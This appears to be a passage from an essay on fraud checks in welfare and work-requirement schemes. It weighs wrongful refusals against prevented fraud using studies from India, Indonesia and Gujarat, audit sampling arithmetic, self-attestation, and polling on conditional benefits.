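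In the original example, the check is worth using only if stopping one fake matters at least 1.7 times as much as refusing one honest person. Whether it does depends on what the refused person loses. A student who has to repeat a weekend of service loses far less than a diabetic who goes without insurance. Americans seem to lean towards protecting honest claimants of health benefits. In a June 2026 poll by KFF (2026), 72% said Medicaid should put eligible people's access to care first even if some fraud occurs, and 27% put preventing fraud first. The question gave home care and hospice care as examples, so people might answer differently about healthy adults who have to work.

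Official accounts can hide how much honest people lose because of a check. If each claim is worth $300, the office in the example spends $36,300 less after introducing the check. It may report the whole sum as fraud prevented, although $22,800 of it would have gone to honest people.

A second review of the rejected claims can correct most of the wrong rejections. At half an hour each, the 121 cases would take about 60 hours. If the reviewer used different evidence, upheld nine in ten of the correct rejections and reversed 95% of the wrong ones, the office would still stop about 40 fakes and refuse only four honest people. But reviews help only people who ask for them. If half of the wrongly rejected people never asked, about 40 honest people would still be refused.

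### Identity checks in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand

Two large studies in India by the same economists measured the effects of stricter checks in practice. The first concerned MGNREGA, the rural work scheme that later adopted the attendance app. In Andhra Pradesh, officials could record work under the name of a real person who hadn't done any, and keep the wage. The state introduced smartcards that confirmed recipients' identity biometrically when they collected wages or pensions. Local staff employed by banks paid them in their villages.

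Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received the payment card system. After two years, only about half of payments used the cards. The researchers compared all the subdistricts due to start early with those still waiting, so their results include places where the rollout went badly.

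Households in the early subdistricts earned 24% more from the work scheme, while the government spent the same amount. The share of wages that went missing between the government and workers fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. The share of households that reported doing some work under the scheme was 7 percentage points higher than the 42% in the comparison areas. Officials could no longer easily collect wages in other people's names, so they apparently gave people real work instead.

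The cards confirmed who collected the money, but not who did the work. They still reduced invented work, because the person named in the record now had to collect the wage in person. The earnings figures came from a household survey, and respondents could in principle have lied on officials' behalf, so the researchers also visited worksites unannounced. They counted 39% more workers in the early subdistricts. That estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own, but it is consistent with the survey.

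Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Muralidharan and colleagues valued the time saved at $4.5 million, which alone exceeded the system's $4 million cost for the work scheme. The system also reduced theft by $38.5 million a year.

Honest people did much worse in Jharkhand, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied stricter biometric checks on subsidised food, India's largest social protection programme. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, they randomised which areas first had to use the checks. According to a 2020 working-paper version, the requirement did not reduce theft by itself, and people who had not already registered an identity number received 10% less. The state then began using records of the checks to decide how much grain to send to the shops. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. The published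 study estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost" recipients. The Wire reported that the researchers surveyed a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88% belonged to genuine households. If so, only about 12% of the cancellations removed a ghost, far below the 37% in the invented example. Some genuine households may have held a second card or stopped qualifying, so not every one of their cancellations was necessarily a mistake. LibTech's totals for workers deleted in Andhra Pradesh in 2025 don't include a similar survey.

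The fall in theft is the most disputed result. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors objected that the researchers' summaries implied an experiment had shown that biometric checks cut theft, when the study contained no such evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation. The objection is right about the randomised part of the study. Theft fell only after the state changed how it allocated grain, and the evidence for that fall is a comparison over time.

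The most obvious difference between the states is that Andhra Pradesh never made the biometric check compulsory. People who had no card, or whose check failed, could still collect their money. The researchers first regarded this as a loophole, and it may explain why some fake recipients remained. They later concluded that the state had probably been wise to accept some fraud to exclude fewer genuine people.

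Andhra Pradesh also paid people sooner and closer to home, even those without cards, whereas fingerprint checks at ration shops gave customers no benefit. The checks were better suited to some frauds than others. A biometric check can expose a wage paid to an absent worker, because that fraud depends on a false identity. But a shopkeeper can check a woman's fingerprint, hand her 20 kilograms of grain and record 25. When the state then sent less grain to shops that should have had some left, shopkeepers who had already sold it could pass the shortage on to their customers.

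These explanations fit the results, but neither trial tested them directly. The trials covered different programmes, states and years, and neither randomised whether people had a way round the check.

### Auditing the people who sign

An agency can check attesters instead of adding a test for every claimant. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured how the prospect of an audit affected 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received funding but before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group that they would certainly be audited.

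When the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also built test roads to allow for the material that even honest builders lose. He counted the difference between the village's accounts and the estimated cost as missing money. The missing share fell from 27.7% of spending to 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit.

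Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and few if any gave them enough evidence for a prosecution, so the chance of serious punishment stayed low. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps to replace the money they could no longer take.

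Language models can make procedural faults much rarer by keeping a perfect set of receipts, but they cannot put gravel into a road. Audits that examine only paperwork will therefore become less useful, while a physical check like the engineers' survey will still detect missing gravel.

Each government audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggested that auditing perhaps a quarter or half of the villages might be better value, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits but the deterrent effect may level off.

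The same idea applies to a charity that confirms volunteer hours. If 10% of its records are false and an auditor checks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The auditor therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false record.

| Share of records that are false | 5 records checked | 20 records checked | 50 records checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
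| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The auditor has to choose the records, since a dishonest charity would offer only genuine ones. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every false record. If she recognised only half of them, her chance of finding one in the 88% case would drop to 64%.

Someone who sells many letters is much easier to catch than any one buyer. In the earlier example, an office that could follow up only 50 of 400 letters had a 10% chance of catching each forger. If one charity had signed 30 of the false letters, the office would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one, and could then examine the charity's other letters. This works only if the office doesn't rely on the seller to confirm the letters.

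An auditor therefore needs evidence that the attester does not control. Other people on the shift can describe who was there, if the auditor chooses them and talks to them separately. The charity's clients can say whether it runs the activity at all. The auditor can also arrive unannounced on a Saturday, count the volunteers, and compare that count with the number the charity later certifies for that day, which can expose a rota that AI has padded with false names.

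Audit visits take staff time. If a visit costs $400, it adds $2 to the cost of each certificate at a charity that certifies 200 people a year, and $100 at a charity that certifies four. But if an agency saved money by visiting only large charities, sellers of fake certificates could avoid audits by staying small, so the agency should give every charity some chance of a visit.

It also matters who chooses and pays the person who confirms a record. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors and often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one air pollutant, but the actual share was 59%, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

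Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement on a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned each plant a random auditor, paid a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

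Volunteer letters resemble Gujarat's old system, because claimants choose who certifies their hours and some pay the certifier. A court could instead assign people to hosts and pay each host a flat sum per person, regardless of how many hours it certified. That would help with the cost charities complain about, but claimants would lose their choice of host, and someone assigned to a food bank across town might have no way to get there.

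Villagers can also keep watch, though this works unevenly. Olken invited hundreds of people in some villages to the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, and less of the wage money went missing, but there was no effect on materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their wages, while the whole village shared the harm from a thin layer of gravel. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the same experiment and found that inviting villagers had a large effect where there was no audit, but none where there was one. An agency that adds official audits may therefore lose some of the villagers' unpaid scrutiny. Auditors who keep returning to the same places may also become easier to bribe, so Olken suggested rotating them.

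### Results, records and people's word

Some schemes could avoid most of these checks by not asking for proof of effort. The simplest alternative is to pay for a result that an official can inspect, such as a trench of a given length or a pass in a supervised exam. Nobody then needs to know how long the work took. This is the best choice when the scheme exists to produce that result.

Paying by results suits care and companionship badly, because they leave little to measure. It also pays least to people who work slowly because they are old or ill, whom a benefit scheme may most want to help. It stops making sense as income support where AI can produce the result cheaply. A library that pays people for each corrected page, for example, could run the software itself instead.

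An agency can instead rely on records that already exist. Claimants then submit nothing they could forge, and officials can settle most renewals without sending a letter, as Nebraska says it does. But records can also contain errors and lies. In Andhra Pradesh, officials entered work that nobody had done into the government's own records. A wage record is more reliable when the employer pays tax on the wages it reports, because inventing a job then costs money every month. Accepting only wage records would exclude most volunteers and carers, as it would under a participation income.

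Self-attestation with random audits treats those people better. Suppose the office with 1,000 claims accepted them all on the claimants' word, then investigated 100 at random with a careful check that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly rejected 1% of honest claims. It would refuse about one honest person instead of 76, but it would also pay about 45 of the 50 fake claims.

To deter people, the office would have to punish the few it caught severely. A claimant would have a 9% chance of being caught, so only a penalty of about $8,900 would deter someone who saved $800 by faking a month of service. Many claimants could not pay that, and some of those facing it would be innocent. Repeated audits would allow smaller penalties, because someone who faked 12 months in a row would have a 68% chance of being caught if the office drew a new sample every month. Self-attestation therefore works better for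 continuing benefits than for a single large reward, such as the years Britain proposed to take off the wait for settlement.

### Dropping the condition

If a scheme pays people whether or not they contribute, nobody can gain by faking a contribution. An unconditional payment to everyone would need little more than proof of personhood, although credential renting would remain a problem. Carers would not have to keep diaries, charities would not have to sign letters, and nobody would lose their health insurance by missing a deadline, as some people in Arkansas seem to have done. Dropping a requirement to do useless work would lose only its effect of deterring people who don't need the money.

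That loss can be large, as the earlier workfare example showed, though good income records could reduce it. Those records cannot replace useful work, and a food bank that depends on people who are required to come will have fewer workers.

The strongest political objection is that voters support benefits more readily when recipients do something in return. In February 2025, 62% of Americans favoured requiring nearly all adults on Medicaid to work or look for work, according to KFF's *Poll*. Support fell to 32% after people heard that most recipients already worked and that many could lose coverage over paperwork, but rose to 77% after they heard that the requirement would reserve Medicaid for the elderly, disabled people and low-income children. Medicaid recipients with jobs reacted similarly in KFF's *Working Medicaid Enrollees Value Work But Are Wary About Work Requirements* (2025), with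 support dropping from 53% to a quarter once they heard more. These opinions are real, but good arguments from either side can change them substantially.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that conditions increase public support for payments, though perhaps less than politicians assume. *Do Conditionalities Increase Support for Government Transfers?* (Zucco, Luna and Baykal, 2020) reports survey experiments in Brazil and Turkey in which conditional payments were only marginally more popular than similar unconditional ones. The gap was much larger among better-off people, who are the least likely to support such payments and whose taxes may be needed to fund them. *Who's in for no strings* reports an experiment in Spain in March 2019, in which support for a universal basic income did not translate into a preference for it over the alternatives.

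Public support also depends on the type of condition. Roost (2025), in *Social Acceptance of Social Transfer Policies*, asked 2,401 Brazilians to choose repeatedly between two imaginary cash programmes whose features varied at random. Requiring recipients to attend personal finance training raised support most, regular health check-ups also raised it, and compulsory work on public construction raised it least.

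If that result holds elsewhere, a government could keep much of the political benefit of a condition without counting hours of work. Clinics already record who came for a check-up, and patients must attend in person. Training would need a classroom or a supervised test to stop AI agents from completing it for recipients. But Roost's respondents judged the conditions themselves, not how easily recipients could fake them.
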